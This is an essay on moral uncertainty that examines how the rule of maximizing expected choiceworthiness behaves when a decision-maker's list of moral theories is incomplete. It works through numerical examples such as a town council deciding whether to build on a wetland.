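# Maximizing expected choiceworthiness when the set of moral theories is incomplete

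## What does maximizing expected choiceworthiness assume about the list of theories?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. A woman with £20 to spare may know how many children the money would protect from malaria but not whether she must give it away or may spend it on dinner, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Members of a government may agree on every effect of a carbon tax but not know how to weigh people now alive against people who will live later. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord start from these two cases in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They point out that nobody will settle the underlying questions soon and that people have to act in the meantime.

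Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians disagreed about how to act under moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, often using abortion as a test case, and Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) brought it steadier attention. Much of the debate since then has concerned one rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which averages over a list of moral theories. Someone has to draw up that list, and philosophers are still developing theories that could belong on it.

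### The rule

A moral theory, in this literature, is a view that ranks the options in a choice by the strength of the moral reasons for them, and sometimes also fixes by how much one option beats another. Utilitarianism, on which the best option is the one that produces the most total well-being, is the stock example. The strength of the reasons for an option, on a given theory, is the option's choiceworthiness. A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is then

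EC(*a*) = Σ P(T) × CW_T(*a*)

where P(T) is the person's credence in theory T, CW_T(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on that theory, and the sum runs over every theory on her list. Under MEC she chooses the option with the highest total.

Take a town that owns a wetland. It may build on the land (option A) or leave it alone (option B). The council takes two theories seriously. On Theory 1, what counts is the good that new houses would do for the people who need them. On Theory 2, the town holds the wetland in trust for later generations. The council has credence 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2, and the scores are these:

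| | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| B: leave | 0 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

A wins by 6 to 2, a lead of 4, and the council builds.

In this case the option favored by the more credible theory wins, but that doesn't always happen. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that gives priority to close family. On the impartial theory, a gift to a malaria charity scores 1000 and a gift to relatives scores 10. On the family theory, the scores are 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. The charity wins even though the family theory is more probable, because the difference between the two gifts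 is much larger on the impartial theory.

### Why treat moral doubt like doubt about facts?

Defenders of MEC base their case on an analogy with ordinary risk. Susan, a doctor, has a patient, Greg, who has either condition A or condition C, with equal probability. One drug cures A and kills a patient with C, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either condition. Susan would be reckless to give him anything but the third drug, even though she knows it is not the best one for him.

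MacAskill and colleagues then give Susan a moral version of the problem. She has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and splitting it would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that welfare adds up across individuals. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne scores 50, splitting the vial scores 49 and treating Charlotte scores 0. If it counts in full, the scores are 50, 98 and 100. The averages are 50, 73.5 and 50, so MEC favors splitting the vial.

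Two simpler rules never select the split, because it is second best on both of Susan's theories. My Favorite Theory is the rule of following the theory one finds most probable, and My Favorite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Anyone who thinks that treating only one patient would be a reckless gamble therefore has a strong reason to favor a rule that considers stakes as well as probabilities.

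It does not yet single out MEC. For that, MacAskill and colleagues rely on the more general thought that people are unsure about many kinds of things, but nobody adopts a new theory of rational choice for each kind. Makins, stating the defenders' case, says there is not one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. The standard theory for every kind is expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Unless someone can show that moral propositions are special, the same theory should apply to them.

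It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if a fundamental moral truth could not have been otherwise and so has no "chance" of being false. The digits of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. However, standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so a formal account of doubt about π or about ethics has to depart from it somewhere. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the details for another time.

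Some philosophers reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness altogether. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral credences are usually irrelevant to how she should act, since otherwise sincere belief in a vile morality would excuse vile conduct. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, finds no normatively interesting sense of "ought" that depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts. If they are right, a gap in someone's list of theories is not itself a problem, because the list has no bearing on what she ought to do.

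### Units, and why only differences count

The numbers in the wetland table carry less information than they seem to. A theory that yields such scores fixes them only up to a choice of zero and unit, as a thermometer scale does for temperature. If CW represents a theory, so does *k* × CW + *c*, for any positive *k* and any *c*. Scores like these are on an interval scale, which fixes the ratios between differences, for example that A beats B by twice as much as B beats some third option.

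The choice of zero does not affect the comparison. Adding 100 to both of Theory 2's scores gives A 100 and B 105. The totals become 46 and 42, so A still leads by 4. Adding the same amount to all of a theory's scores changes every option's total equally, so the differences between totals stay the same. One can therefore work with differences alone. A is ahead by 10 on Theory 1, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 to its overall lead, and behind by 5 on Theory 2, which subtracts 0.4 × 5 = 2.

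Changing a theory's unit, however, can change which option wins. If we multiply Theory 2's scores by 4, B gets 20 and A stays at 0. The theory's ranking and ratios are the same as before, but B now wins by 8 to 6. At a multiplier of 3, the options tie. So nothing inside Theory 2 settles what the council should do, and the rule also needs an exchange rate between the two theories' units. Theories are unit-comparable when there is such a rate, so that a difference in choiceworthiness on one can be measured against a difference on the other.

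Whether there are such facts is the most disputed question about MEC. Hedden illustrates why it matters with two views about population, one on which total happiness matters and one on which average happiness does. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one measures value by total happiness on the first view and by average happiness on the second, MEC favors the policy unless one is more than 99.99999999 percent confident in the second view. Other units would give other thresholds, and Hedden sees no principled reason to prefer any particular units.

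A natural remedy is to set the theories' scales by the values they agree on. Someone who is sure that welfare has value, and unsure only whether beauty has value too, can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The remedy fails for some pairs of theories, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism, on which a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. Both agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but this agreement doesn't fix a single exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a drug that gives nine more years of life, taking the square root of years lived as the prioritarian measure. For patients aged sixteen, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For patients aged sixty-four, the rate is nearly twice as high.

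MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) restricts MEC to theories that have interval scales and are unit-comparable, because expected choiceworthiness is otherwise undefined. A theory therefore needs a credence, scores, and a rate for converting those scores into other theories' units before it can be included in the sum. Kant's ethics probably doesn't meet these conditions, since it ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, with no meaningful distances between them. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues borrow methods from voting theory, and other writers have proposed a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote.

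### Where the assumption of completeness comes in

*Moral Uncertainty* describes a decision-maker who faces a set of "jointly exhaustive and mutually exclusive" options and spreads her credence over a list of moral theories, labeled T1, T2, T3 and so on. These theories are all "first-order", meaning that they are about what to do, rather than what to do when unsure. An entry is normally a complete theory, such as one particular form of utilitarianism, but it can also be a partly worked-out theory or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. For simplicity, the book generally assumes that she is certain of the facts. Her credences need not be precise, and the framework does not specify whether they are the ones she has or the ones she ought to have.

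MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside where the credences should come from. They argue only that people should be less sure of their favorite moral view than they tend to be. Their reasons are that ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and overconfidence is common. In the psychological research they cite, people who called themselves 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time. MacAskill and colleagues then take the credences as given and ask what to do with them.

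The framework requires the options to be exhaustive but doesn't state the same requirement for the theories. It treats the theories as exhaustive by requiring the credences in them to sum to 1. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) formalize the framework with a set of theories and a function that gives each theory a credence strictly between 0 and 1, with the credences over the whole set summing to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which adapts the framework to artificial agents, justifies this condition in a single line, on the grounds that credences are probabilities and so sum to one across theories.

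That "therefore" assumes that one of the rival hypotheses is certain to be true, since only then must their probabilities sum to 1. The faces of a die meet this condition, and so do Greg's two possible illnesses, because the story stipulates that he has one or the other. The council's theories do not obviously meet it. By entering 0.6 for Theory 1 and 0.4 for Theory 2 in its table, the council assigns credence 0 to both being false, even if it has never considered that possibility.

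The practice can be defended on the ground that MacAskill and colleagues ask which option is "appropriate", not which is right. The appropriate option is roughly the one that a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer if she had the same options and beliefs. They even allow that the truth may lie outside the list. They say that something counts against an option that is impermissible on every theory in which a person has credence, even if the true theory makes it the correct choice. On this standard, a council that had never heard of the true theory could act appropriately in building on the wetland even if building there was wrong.

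Maximizing expected choiceworthiness counts only the theories on a person's list. That seems fair, since nobody can act on a theory she has never encountered. But a rational and conscientious person may well believe that her list is incomplete, and this belief ought to affect what it is appropriate for her to do. The formula does not represent this belief. One could add a catch-all entry, "some theory not on this list", but it would need a choiceworthiness for each option, and it is far from clear what those values could be.

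The formula also does not distinguish between rejecting a theory completely after thinking it through and never having thought of it. MacAskill and colleagues say that a person who has not considered a theory is neither certain nor uncertain about it. They are discussing theories of how to handle moral uncertainty, but the same is true of first-order moral theories. But a theory with credence 0 adds nothing to the sum, and neither does a theory that is left out of it, so the result is the same in both cases.

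### How a list can fall short

The most obvious gap is a missing theory. Suppose that on some moral view, a living system such as a wetland can itself be wronged, regardless of any use people make of it now or later, and that nobody in the town has come across this view. Even if Theories 1 and 2 are well stated and the scores on each are correct, the sum lacks a term for the missing view, and more careful work on the existing terms won't add it.

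Even if the list includes the right theory, the scores can leave out something that matters on it. Suppose Susan accepts only the theory that she should bring about as much welfare as possible, and has never considered that a chimpanzee's welfare might count. She scores her options at 50, 49 and 0, gives Anne the whole vial, and lets Charlotte die to gain one point. Her theory is on the list and may be true, but her scores are wrong because she left out a relevant consideration. The council would make the same mistake if it scored its options on Theory 1 by the good that houses do and forgot that some of the people who need houses also need the wetland to protect them from flooding.

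Finally, a theory on the list may be too coarsely specified. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has credence 0.4 in a form of non-consequentialism and 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is what makes lives go well. She then learns that the second is two slightly different theories and gives each credence 0.3. This reverses her decision under My Favorite Theory, because non-consequentialism now has her highest credence. MEC avoids the reversal if the two versions assign the same scores, because weighting a score by 0.3 twice and adding the results is the same as weighting it by 0.6.

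MEC can go wrong when the versions of a theory differ. Suppose Theory 1, on which A leads by 10, covers two versions that the council finds equally likely. If A leads by 18 on one and by 2 on the other, the average is still 10, so the single entry for Theory 1 was accurate. But if A leads by 10 on one version and trails by 6 on the other, the council was wrong to apply the score of 10 to both. The sum is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, and the council should leave the wetland alone.

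Rule-based theories are especially prone to this, since people write rules with familiar cases in mind. Szabo and Modgil use the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, whose drafters had not thought of ambulances. They propose lowering one's credence in rule-based theories when a situation is novel. Another remedy is to write the exception into the rule, which changes the score but leaves the credence unchanged.

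The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Because an entry on the list may be a single consideration, one can always describe a neglected consideration as a missing theory, namely the old theory with the consideration added, and the arithmetic works either way. But the cases differ in where the credence for the new theory comes from. When Susan realizes that Charlotte's welfare might count, she can divide her existing credence in maximizing welfare between a version that includes chimpanzees and one that does not. When the council first hears that a wetland can be wronged, it has no such credence to divide, so it must take whatever it gives the new theory from Theories 1 and 2, which already share all of its credence.

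## What does the rule do when the true theory is missing?

Suppose that the town's wetland is the last home of a species of snail, and that the true moral theory is one nobody on the council has come across, on which species matter in themselves, whether or not any person benefits from them. Building would wipe out the snail, so on this theory, Theory 3, option A scores −30 and option B scores 0, in the same units as the council's other scores. The council adds up its two columns as before, finds that A beats B by 6 to 2, and builds. It loses 30 units by building, three times the largest loss it had thought possible, which was the 10 units it would lose by leaving the land alone if Theory 1 were true.

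The council had never heard of Theory 3, so it could not have weighed it. But we can calculate how much credence in it would have changed the council's decision, and this shows when a missing theory matters.

### The tipping point

Suppose the council gives Theory 3 a credence of *q*. The simplest way to keep the total at 1 is to multiply each of its other credences by 1 − *q*, which leaves Theory 1 one and a half times as probable as Theory 2. This is the rule of reverse Bayesianism, and whether people should follow it when they discover a theory is a separate question. If *q* is 0.1, the credences become 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1. Option A then scores 5.4 − 3 = 2.4 and option B scores 1.8, so the council still builds, but by a small margin. If *q* is 0.15, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1.7, so the council leaves the land alone.

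To find the point where the decision flips, take the lead of 4 that A has on the listed theories, which now gets a weight of 1 − *q*, and subtract the deficit of 30 that it has on Theory 3, which gets a weight of *q*:

(1 − *q*) × 4 − *q* × 30 = 4 − 34*q*

This is zero when *q* is 4/34, or about 12 percent. In general, if the listed theories together favor A by *D* and the missing theory favors B by *L*, adding the missing theory reverses the choice when

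*q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

With *D* fixed at 4, the credence needed falls quickly as the missing theory's stakes rise:

| Lead for B on the missing theory (*L*) | Credence needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 396 | 1% |

The size of the lead under the listed theories matters just as much. If the council had multiplied Theory 2's scores by 3, the options would have tied (*D* = 0), and any credence at all in Theory 3 would have decided between them. A missing theory can therefore change a close decision much more easily than a lopsided one.

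Like everything else in MEC, the formula depends on an exchange rate. If the council measured Theory 3 in units half as large, A would score −60 and the tipping point would drop to 4/64, or about 6 percent. Anyone who doubts that there are facts about how such units compare should also doubt that there is a fact about where the tipping point lies.

Many omissions do not change the choice. If the missing theory also favors building, adding it cannot reverse the choice, whatever credence the council gives it. If it is indifferent between the options, A's lead shrinks to 4 × (1 − *q*), which stays above zero unless the council becomes certain of the new theory. If it favors leaving the land alone by only 1 point, the council would need a credence above 80 percent to change its choice, and few people would give that much to a view they had just encountered. In that last case the council makes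 the wrong choice according to the true theory, but it would almost certainly have done the same with the theory on its list. The effect of an omission also depends on the choice, since a theory that is indifferent about the wetland may assign very different values to the options when the council turns to the fishing rights.

A missing theory can do more damage when a compromise is available. In the earlier case, Susan has one vial of medicine for Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, giving Anne the whole vial beats splitting it by 50 to 49. If it counts in full, splitting beats giving it all to Anne by 98 to 50. So *D* is 1, *L* is 48, and the tipping point is 1/49, about 2 percent. A doctor who thinks there is a 3 percent chance that Charlotte's welfare counts should split the vial and save both patients. The Susan who had never considered that possibility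 let Charlotte die, although even that much credence in it would have led her to split the vial.

### A credence of zero

Part of MEC's appeal is that it gives people some protection in case a theory they think is probably false turns out to be true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She has credence 1/3 in Kantian ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, and credence 2/3 in utilitarianism, on which telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. The expected choiceworthiness is 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying. Under MEC, she should tell the truth, even though she thinks it more likely than not that she ought to lie.

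The tipping-point formula implies that she should not lie if her credence in Kantian ethics is above 1/111 (just under 1 percent). But someone who had never come across the Kantian view would lie, even if the Kantian score were −100 million.

Baker's own complaint about MEC is nearly the opposite. He argues that the rule is fanatical, meaning that a very improbable theory can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. The wetland example shows both problems. If the council had a credence of one in a million in Theory 3, it would have to leave the land alone once Theory 3's score for building fell below about −4 million. With no credence in Theory 3, it would build however low that score was.

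Ignorance is a poor safeguard against fanaticism because it does not exclude theories according to their plausibility. The council may have read about a preposterous theory and given it a credence of one in a million, so that theory counts in the sum, while a sensible theory that nobody has mentioned to the council does not. Baker considers the proposal that people may leave out theories on the basis of what they know, and doubts that it prevents fanaticism in MEC. Whether or not he is right, people can leave out a theory on those grounds only if they have thought about it.

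More evidence would not help the council either, if it treated Theory 3 as having a credence of zero and only updated its credences by Bayes's rule. This means multiplying the credence in each theory by how probable the evidence is if that theory is true, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, so a credence of zero stays at zero. In ethics, the evidence includes intuitions, life experiences and arguments, as MacAskill and colleagues note.

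Suppose the council members visit the wetland, see the snails, and become convinced that wiping them out would be wrong. Suppose also that this conviction is twenty times as likely if Theory 3 is true as it is if either of the others is. A council that began with a credence of 1 percent in Theory 3 should move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 20 to 99, a credence of about 17 percent. That is past the tipping point, so it should leave the land alone. A council that began with a credence of zero will stay at zero however many times it visits. If the conviction fits Theory 2 a little better than Theory 1, that council will count it as evidence for Theory 2.

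To do better, the council has to add a theory to its list and give it credence taken from the old ones. This differs from updating, which only moves credence among theories that already have some.

### Nothing in the table looks wrong

The council could not tell any of this from its table, because the table would be exactly the same if its two theories really were the only possibilities. The credences sum to 1, each option has a total, and one total is the highest by a comfortable margin.

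The usual check of varying the credences does not help when the true theory is missing, because it only moves credence between Theory 1 and Theory 2. A careful council might worry that its credence of 0.6 in Theory 1 is too precise and try other values. It would be reassured to find that building wins whenever that credence is above one third, since it could then be badly wrong about the balance between the two theories and still make the same choice.

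The council could also ask whether to think longer before it acts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought longer about humans and chimpanzees and explains her reasons. They think she clearly ought to buy it. Suppose the council could buy a similar letter. If it learned that Theory 1 was true, it would build and get 10, and if it learned that Theory 2 was true, it would leave the land alone and get 5. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Building without reading the letter gives 6, so the council should value the letter at 2 points. But the letter would actually describe Theory 3 and save the council from a loss of 30. If both of the listed theories had favored building, the same calculation would have valued the letter at zero, however much the council had left out.

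The council's reaction to the verdict might reveal that the true theory is missing. *Epistemic modesty in ethics* (Laskowski 2017) describes how philosophers find flaws in their theories by trying them on cases. In one example, taken from Fred Feldman, a man could spend the afternoon gardening, for 12 units of pleasure, or going to the dump, for 8. Before that he could gather his garden tools, which is slightly unpleasant, or load the truck, which is slightly pleasant. A simple theory that requires the most pleasant available act at each moment implies that he must load the truck now and garden later. But if he loads the truck, he won't be able to garden. This absurd result shows that the theory failed to account for the fact that acts come in sequences.

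In the same way, a council member who felt uneasy about the vote to build might look for a reason and find Theory 3. She might instead decide that she was being sentimental, or that she had given Theory 2 too little credence. She could not tell from the calculation which explanation was right.

### Is the rule at fault, or the list?

A defender of MEC can accept all of this and deny that it counts against the rule, which is meant to pick out appropriate options rather than right ones. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish judging how well a person's preferences fit her moral beliefs from judging whether those beliefs are true. They compare this to the case of someone whom an evil demon has deceived about the world, who may reason perfectly well from her experiences and still know almost nothing. The council is similarly ill-informed, and perhaps unlucky, but it has not been irrational.

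A complete list of theories does not prevent wrong choices either. When Susan splits the vial, as MEC recommends, she can be certain that she is doing something slightly wrong, yet MacAskill and colleagues think it is the appropriate choice. So an occasional wrong choice can't be enough to condemn a rule. The council could have made the same mistake with a complete list. If it had known of Theory 3 and given it a credence of 5 percent, A would have kept a lead of 2.3, and the council would still have built, and lost the snails.

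The two cases still differ, because with a complete list the true theory has some influence on the choice. If Charlotte's welfare does count in full, Susan's compromise falls short of the best option by 2 points, whereas a doctor who had never considered the possibility would fall short by 50. And if the council gave Theory 3 a credence of 5 percent, it would stop building once *L* rose above 76, since 4/(4 + 76) is 5 percent. When the true theory is missing, the choice stays the same however high the stakes on that theory rise. The defender has shown that a wrong choice is not by itself evidence of a bad rule, but it doesn't follow that the two kinds of wrong choice are equally excusable.

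How much the council is to blame depends partly on what it did beforehand. MacAskill and colleagues excuse Susan because she considered all the available information about the moral views that bear on her choice. They would not praise her if she had formed her credences on blind faith. By that standard, the council has an excuse for missing Theory 3 if it consulted widely, but not if it stopped at the first two theories it thought of. In either case, any criticism applies to how the council formed its beliefs, not to the rule for acting on them.

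Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, builds this kind of criticism into the standard itself. He is replying to Harman's example of a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he suspects that driving is inconsistent with the proper role of women. If what the father ought to do depended on his own credences, his refusal might be right in some sense. Sepielli makes it depend instead on what he calls epistemic probabilities, the kind people mean when they say there is a slight chance of something. The father may be fairly confident in his view of women, but Sepielli would say there is almost no chance that it is true. By the same reasoning, someone who knows about Theory 3 and finds it plausible could say there is a fair chance that it is true, and so the council ought to have left the land alone, whatever its credences were.

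But Sepielli also wants the standard to guide people. He thinks the right act, in this sense, is a person's best try at doing what she has most reason to do, and that an act can't be her best try unless she can see that it is. The council can't see which act is its best try if that depends on Theory 3. So a standard that included Theory 3 would be useful for criticizing the council afterwards but would not help it decide.

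Hedden gives a reason to hold people to a higher standard about morality than about facts. Someone who reasonably mistakes rat poison for painkillers and gives it to a friend with a headache has no way to know what it is. But if the basic truths of morality are a priori, that is, knowable without any particular experience, then everyone is in a position to know them, however hard they are to see. On this view, the council had the means to find Theory 3 and failed to use them.

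Hedden adds that if moral truths are a priori, any evidence a person has entails them. If her credences ought to match her evidence in this strict sense, she ought to be certain of the true theory, which leaves no moral uncertainty for MEC to handle. Hedden rejects MEC and so can accept this result, but a defender of MEC should not want it. Anyone who wants to blame the council's beliefs and keep the rule therefore needs a less strict standard, which requires only the credences that are reasonable for people with limited time and ability. But reasonable people with these limits will often miss the true theory.

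People will also often know that they have probably missed the true theory, and the defense is weakest in those cases. After the gardener case, Laskowski repairs the simple theory and tries it on new cases, and each time another omission comes to light. The theory has to distinguish what someone could do from what he would actually do, and then what each person ought to do from what people ought to do together. Laskowski infers that people will always be unaware of some morally significant features, and that nobody will ever believe the true theory in full detail, though they can know a good deal about it.

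Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably is too. The Romans, Williams notes, kept slaves but thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice.

Both arguments are inconclusive. Laskowski's generalizes from one family of theories, and many of the refinements he describes would not change most choices. A society can also do great wrong by ignoring a theory that some of its members already hold, which is a different failing from lacking the theory. But a council that has read Laskowski and Williams has some evidence that its list is incomplete, which bears on what it should do. If it gives all of its credence to Theories 1 and 2, it ignores its own belief that the list may be incomplete.

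Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* gives an example in which MEC, as usually formulated, leaves out evidence a person has. An angel who is honest and knows what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows it contains a creature, either an azzip or a buzzip, and thinks the two equally likely. She also thinks two moral theories equally likely. On one, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and on the other the values are reversed. Opening the box therefore averages −0.5 on each theory, so the usual rule favors leaving it closed. But Heloise knows from the angel that opening it would be good whichever theory is true. Podgorski proposes scoring an option under each theory using the probabilities of an azzip and a buzzip if that theory were true. If the first theory is true, the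 box must contain an azzip, and if the second is true, a buzzip, so opening it scores 1 on both.

Heloise's beliefs are in order, so the fault in her case lies with the usual formula, and Podgorski can fix it. The council's case is only partly like hers, because she knows which way her evidence points, while the council may know that a theory is missing without knowing whether it favors building. Podgorski defends, at least as a rule of thumb, the principle that a person ought to do what she knows a fully informed and reasonable version of herself would advise. That principle doesn't help a council that can't guess what the advice would be.

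Sometimes, though, people can guess what a missing theory would recommend. Suppose the council has good reason to trust an adviser's judgment. She reads its table, accepts both theories and all the scores, and says the council should not build, but she has to leave before she can explain why. The council now has a reason to think the table leaves out something that counts against building. It should not ignore her advice just because she didn't give it a theory to add to the table.

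The defender's last reply is that a council in this position has made a mistake about its credences. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the truth is not on its list, its credences in Theories 1 and 2 should add up to 0.9, and it can't blame MEC for the results of using the wrong numbers. The defender is right about the credences, but correcting them doesn't change the choice. If the council lowers them to 0.54 and 0.36 and does nothing else, the totals become 5.4 and 1.8, and building wins by the same ratio as before. Leaving the last 10 percent without a score has the same effect on the choice as assuming that the missing theory values the options equally, and the council has no grounds for that assumption. To use its new belief, it would have to say what the options are worth on a theory that it can't describe.

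MacAskill and colleagues recommend MEC only in some situations and expect others to call for different rules. As an analogy, they mention that one might maximize expected value when one can assign probabilities to all the possible outcomes, but choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when one has no idea of the probabilities. So they can say that a council which believes its list of theories is incomplete is not yet in a position to apply MEC, and they need not say that it should build. This answer avoids bad advice, but if Laskowski is right about how ethics works, it also means that nobody who has thought about the matter can apply MEC without first deciding what to do about the missing theories.

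## Could the list be completed, and if not, how much credence should unlisted theories get?

A council that believes its list of moral theories is incomplete could add every possible theory, give each some credence, and apply MEC to the result. It would then not have to estimate the probability that the true theory is missing from the list.

### Listing every possible theory

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, gives a reason to think that this can't work. He argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under definitions that assume very little about what a moral theory must be like. He also argues that any account of how to decide under moral uncertainty, including MEC's rivals, must have pathological consequences.

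Such weak definitions can lead to such a strong conclusion because the less a definition requires, the more theories satisfy it, and there can be too many theories to have probabilities at all. A short counting argument shows how this can happen, though it is no substitute for Côté's proof.

The list cannot be completed if a moral theory is any way of sorting options into the permissible and the impermissible, and if for every theory there is an act of swearing to live by that theory alone. Three options allow eight theories, because each option can be either permissible or impermissible. A theorem that Georg Cantor proved in 1891 implies that there are always more theories than options, even when there are infinitely many options. But the oaths are themselves options, since it can be right or wrong to swear one, so there are at least as many options as theories. Because of this contradiction,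 no collection can contain every option and every theory. A person can only spread her credence over a definite collection, and the sum in MEC runs over one. If there is no collection of all theories, there is no expected choiceworthiness over all theories.

A defender of MEC can reply that this definition is far too broad. Most ways of sorting options into two groups follow no pattern, and nobody could state them or commit to living by them. If we admit only theories that someone could write down, each is a finite string of symbols, so we can order them, shortest first, and give them credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

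This list is not too big, but the expected choiceworthiness may still not exist. Suppose that building on the wetland trails by 2 on the first theory, leads by 4 on the second, trails by 8 on the third, and so on. Multiplying these differences by the theories' credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives −1, +1, −1 and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 and never settles. It would settle if credence shrank faster than the stakes grew, but a defender would have to justify that condition, and it is hard to see why a theory should be less probable just because it treats a choice as more important.

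The defender's better reply is that nobody has such a list. MacAskill and Ord recommend MEC when all the views "under consideration" meet their conditions, and a person considers only a limited number of views. With ten theories and ten finite scores, the sum always exists. I think this answers the objection that MEC is undefined for real people, but it gives up on completing the list.

One could also try to complete a restricted list. *What Matters and How It Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) shows that one can describe any moral theory in a very large class by specifying which properties of the options matter and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Suppose only three properties could matter, for example whether an act helps someone, breaks a promise or harms a later generation. An option can have any of eight combinations of these, and there are 40,320 ways to rank eight combinations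 without ties, which a computer could list in a moment.

This would help someone who was sure she had all the relevant properties and was unsure only how to weigh them. But the council lacked Theory 3 because it had never considered that the survival of a species could count. Trying every way of weighing the properties it already had would not have produced that theory.

### Every theory and its reversal

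Even a complete list would need credences, and the list itself offers no help with them. Every theory T has a reversal, −T, which gives each option the same score with the opposite sign. On the reversal of utilitarianism, the best option is the one that produces the least well-being. Suppose the council adds the reversals of its two original theories and divides its credence equally within each pair:

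| | Theory 1 (0.3) | Reversal of 1 (0.3) | Theory 2 (0.2) | Reversal of 2 (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: leave | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The options tie, and they would still tie if the council added a thousand more pairs in the same way. In general, the lead of option *a* over option *b* is

Σ [P(T) − P(−T)] × [CW_T(*a*) − CW_T(*b*)]

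with one term for each pair. Only the gap between a theory's credence and its reversal's credence affects the result. If the council gives Theory 1 a credence of 0.5 and its reversal 0.1, and gives Theory 2 a credence of 0.3 and its reversal 0.1, building scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and leaving the land alone scores 0.2 × 5 = 1.

Pain seems bad to almost everyone, which is a good reason to give the reversal of utilitarianism almost no credence. But this reason comes from a moral judgment. A complete list of theories gives no advice to a person who treats every theory as equally likely, so she needs many such judgments before she can use the list.

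Favoring simple theories doesn't break the tie satisfactorily either. A theory's reversal is only a minus sign longer than the theory in one notation, but it might be shorter in a language whose basic word was "misery" rather than "well-being". Attempts to put different theories on a common scale run into a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to make the variance of every theory's scores equal across all possible options. Because there are infinitely many options, this requires deciding how much weight to give each region of them, and there is no obvious principled way to do so. A probability distribution over all possible theories requires the same kind of decision.

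People have to form their credences by thinking about particular theories, which they can't do for theories that have never occurred to them. They can only set aside some credence for those theories as a group.

### The probability of "none of these"

Abner Shimony called such an entry a catch-all in *Scientific Inference* (1970). De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, explains why the usual Bayesian picture of belief requires one. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. On the usual picture, the space of possibilities is fixed, and people learn to divide it more finely. So if the book could turn out to contain short stories, she must already have had some credence in its being neither a novel nor poetry.

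The standard objection is that nobody can say how much credence unlisted theories should get. De Canson quotes several versions of it. Richard Bradley asks on what basis a person could choose the number, given that she knows nothing about the possibilities. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn point out that the usual considerations for giving a theory an initial probability do not apply to the catch-all, "some theory not on this list", because it isn't based on a theory. In ethics, those considerations might include how simple a theory is and how well it fits people's intuitions. The catch-all has no degree of simplicity, and nobody can try it out on cases.

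The council would also have trouble updating on new evidence. To apply Bayes's rule to the catch-all after visiting the wetland, it would have to guess how likely it was to form its conviction about the snails if some unknown theory were true.

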